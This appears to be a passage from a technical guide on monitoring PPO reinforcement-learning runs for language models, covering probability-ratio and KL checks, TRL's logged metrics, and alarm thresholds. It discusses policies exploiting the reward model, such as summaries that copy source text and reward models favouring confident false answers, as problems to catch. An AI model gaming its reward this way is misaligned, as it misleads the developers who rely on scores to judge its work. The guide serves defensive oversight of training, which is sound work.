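| Value loss takes over a shared gradient norm | Policy and value norms before gradient clipping | Norm after gradient clipping |
| Recorded probabilities are wrong | Probability ratios before the first gradient step | Raw scores |

The last row checks the probability ratios, which should all be 1 before the first gradient step on a batch, apart from rounding. Huang and colleagues turn off dropout, which randomly disables parts of a network during training, because it breaks this equality and makes the KL penalty unreliable. If the code recomputes the old probabilities with the training software, the check can miss a mismatch between the generation and training software. Logging the generator's probabilities as well would reveal the mismatch.

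The ratios should move away from 1 after the first step. If they stay at exactly 1, Lambert suggests a different bug, where the code reuses stored log-probabilities as though they were current. The same bug can keep the share of ratio-clipped tokens near 0%, but a share that low is normal when PPO takes only one step per batch.

KL divergence is best logged both per response and per token. A divergence of 50 per response was a sign of failure in 53-token summaries, where it was about 0.9 per token, but over 8,000 tokens of reasoning it would be only about 0.006 per token.

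### Which responses to read

The responses with the highest raw scores are the best place to look for exploits. If 1% of responses contain an exploit and the reward model scores them as highly as G, a batch of 512 has about five, and they will probably have the five highest scores. A random sample of 20 responses would include at least one only 18% of the time.

The responses with the lowest raw scores show what the policy is learning to avoid, and they may be good responses that the reward model underrates. Zheng and colleagues read the pairs on which their English reward model and the human labels differed most. The model gave low scores to answers that admitted a lack of information and high scores to confident answers with false details. When a user asked for a recipe for the Iraqi dish kleicha, the reply that humans labelled as better asked for more information, but the reward model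 gave a higher score to one that wrongly described the dish as a porridge. The same check is useful during PPO, with an independent judge in place of the human labels.

The next items to log are the responses with the highest and lowest transformed scores. A fixed increasing function preserves the ranking, apart from ties, so these would be the same responses that had the highest and lowest raw scores. If they differ, something other than such a function has changed the scores. Part of the difference may be legitimate, because a group baseline compares each response only with others to the same prompt. For example, a raw score of 3 on a prompt where the average is 0 becomes +3, while a raw score of 6 on a prompt where the average is 5 becomes +1.

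A change in a response's rank has fewer harmless explanations when the responses being ranked share a prompt. The cause is probably a repaired score, a penalty for not finishing, the KL penalty (if the transformed value includes it) or a bug. Sorting by change of rank puts all of these cases at the top of the list. In the earlier example, H would have come first, because a replacement score of zero made it the second-best response.

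Reading only the extremes, however, gives a distorted picture. The top responses rank there partly because the reward model overrated them the most, so they make it look worse than it is on typical text. Extremes also don't show how common a habit is. A random sample of 100 responses gives an estimate, accurate to within about 10 percentage points for a habit found in roughly half of them. The 2019 summariser copied so often that almost any random sample would have shown it to a reader who had the source text alongside.

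Gradual changes are easier to see if the developer samples responses to the same 20 or 30 prompts every so often, with the same generation settings, and compares them with the reference policy's responses. In a similar comparison, Huang and colleagues colour each token by whether the pre-trained model ranked it first, second or third, or lower. The pre-trained model ranked most tokens in the summaries first, and the changes were concentrated at the beginning and end. One could also colour tokens by their weight in the update, to show which parts of the response the update weights most.

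### What TRL logs

TRL's PPO trainer logs enough to follow a run's general course, but most of its metrics are averages. The table compares the metrics in Hugging Face's documentation with those recommended above.

| Quantity | What TRL's PPO trainer lists |
|---|---|
| Raw scores | Mean |
| Score minus KL penalty | Mean |
| Percentiles, or shares clipped and repaired | None |
| KL from the reference policy | Mean |
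| Response length | None |
| Unfinished responses | Number of EOS tokens |
| Advantages | None |
| Probability ratios | Mean, variance and share clipped |
| Value function | Mean loss and share clipped |
| Gradient norm | None |

TRL lists the KL divergence but not response length or perplexity, the other two quantities that Zheng and colleagues found informative. It does log two measures of entropy. `objective/entropy` sums the negative log-probabilities over each response, so it is poor at detecting collapse. For example, a healthy policy might generate 30 tokens at an average of 1.0 each, and a collapsed one 50 tokens at 0.6. Both total 30, although perplexity has fallen from 2.7 to 1.8. `policy/entropy_avg` averages the policy's entropy during optimisation and should show the drop.

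The mean probability ratio needs similar care. The documentation advises that it should stay around 1 and treats values such as 2 or 0.1 as signs of drastic updates. But for tokens sampled from the old policy, the expected ratio is

$$\sum_a \pi_{\text{old}}(a\mid s)\,\frac{\pi_\theta(a\mid s)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(a\mid s)} = 1,$$

however far the new policy has moved. This holds exactly only for fresh samples, since training on a batch makes the new policy depend on it. Even so, a mean near 1 is weak evidence that the updates were small. The variance, which TRL also logs, says more.

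The documentation does not state whether the mean score includes the optional penalty for unfinished responses. A user can find out by setting a very large penalty for one test batch and checking whether the mean score changes.

TRL also prints a table of sample prompts, responses and scores, by default at ten points in a run, or about once every 195 batches for a million episodes in batches of 512. Even two rows can be informative. In the published example, the summary of the post about the friend scores 3.92 but doesn't mention that the writer has had a girlfriend for five years, which is the whole difficulty. The other summary, of a quarrel over a loud television, scores 6.84. It consists almost entirely of the post's title and a run of 16 words copied from the text, and it omits the ending, in which the writer's mother shuts off the internet. Ziegler and colleagues reported this kind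 of copying in 2019, and it appears again here in a current library's own example, though two summaries can't show how common it is.

Without percentiles, the reader can't tell whether 3.92 is a good score or a poor one. The unrounded values, 3.921875 and 6.84375, can both be represented exactly in the 16-bit format bfloat16, whose neighbouring values are 1/64 apart between 2 and 4 and 1/32 apart between 4 and 8. The reward model therefore probably ran in that format, and two good responses whose scores would otherwise differ by 0.01 may well get the same score.

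### Cost and alarms

Computing these figures takes little extra work, because PPO has to keep most of the inputs anyway. Lambert's list of what the program stores for each batch includes the tokens, the mask, the old and reference log-probabilities, the old value predictions and the rewards. Logging twenty 4-byte numbers per response takes 80 megabytes for a million responses. Logging five more for each token would add about a gigabyte if responses have 53 tokens, or 160 gigabytes if they have 8,000. Long reasoning runs might therefore keep token-level values for only 1% of responses and the per-response numbers for all of them.

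The larger demand is on people's time. Someone who reads 30 responses every 100 batches will read nearly 600 in a run of about 1,950 batches, which takes about five hours at half a minute each. Reading more often early in the run would be sensible, since many coding errors are present from the first batch.

Before the first update, the program can score the validation pairs, confirm that each finished response's score comes from its EOS token, compare the rankings given by raw and transformed rewards, and check that every probability ratio is 1. If any of these checks fails, the run shouldn't start.

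Alarms during training are harder to set. With 20 metrics and 1,950 batches, a rule that stops the run whenever a metric is more than three standard deviations from its usual value would be triggered about 105 times by chance, even if every metric followed a normal distribution. Requiring three successive batches beyond the limit would remove most false alarms but delay real ones slightly. The usual values should come from an earlier healthy run with the same reward model, because raw scores and KL divergence are supposed to change during training.

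A few conditions justify stopping the run immediately, such as a NaN in the gradient or a negative correlation between raw and transformed scores within prompts. For other warning signs, the program can save a checkpoint and send someone the five highest-scoring responses. Anyone who reads those responses, including a labeller, should be able to pause the run.
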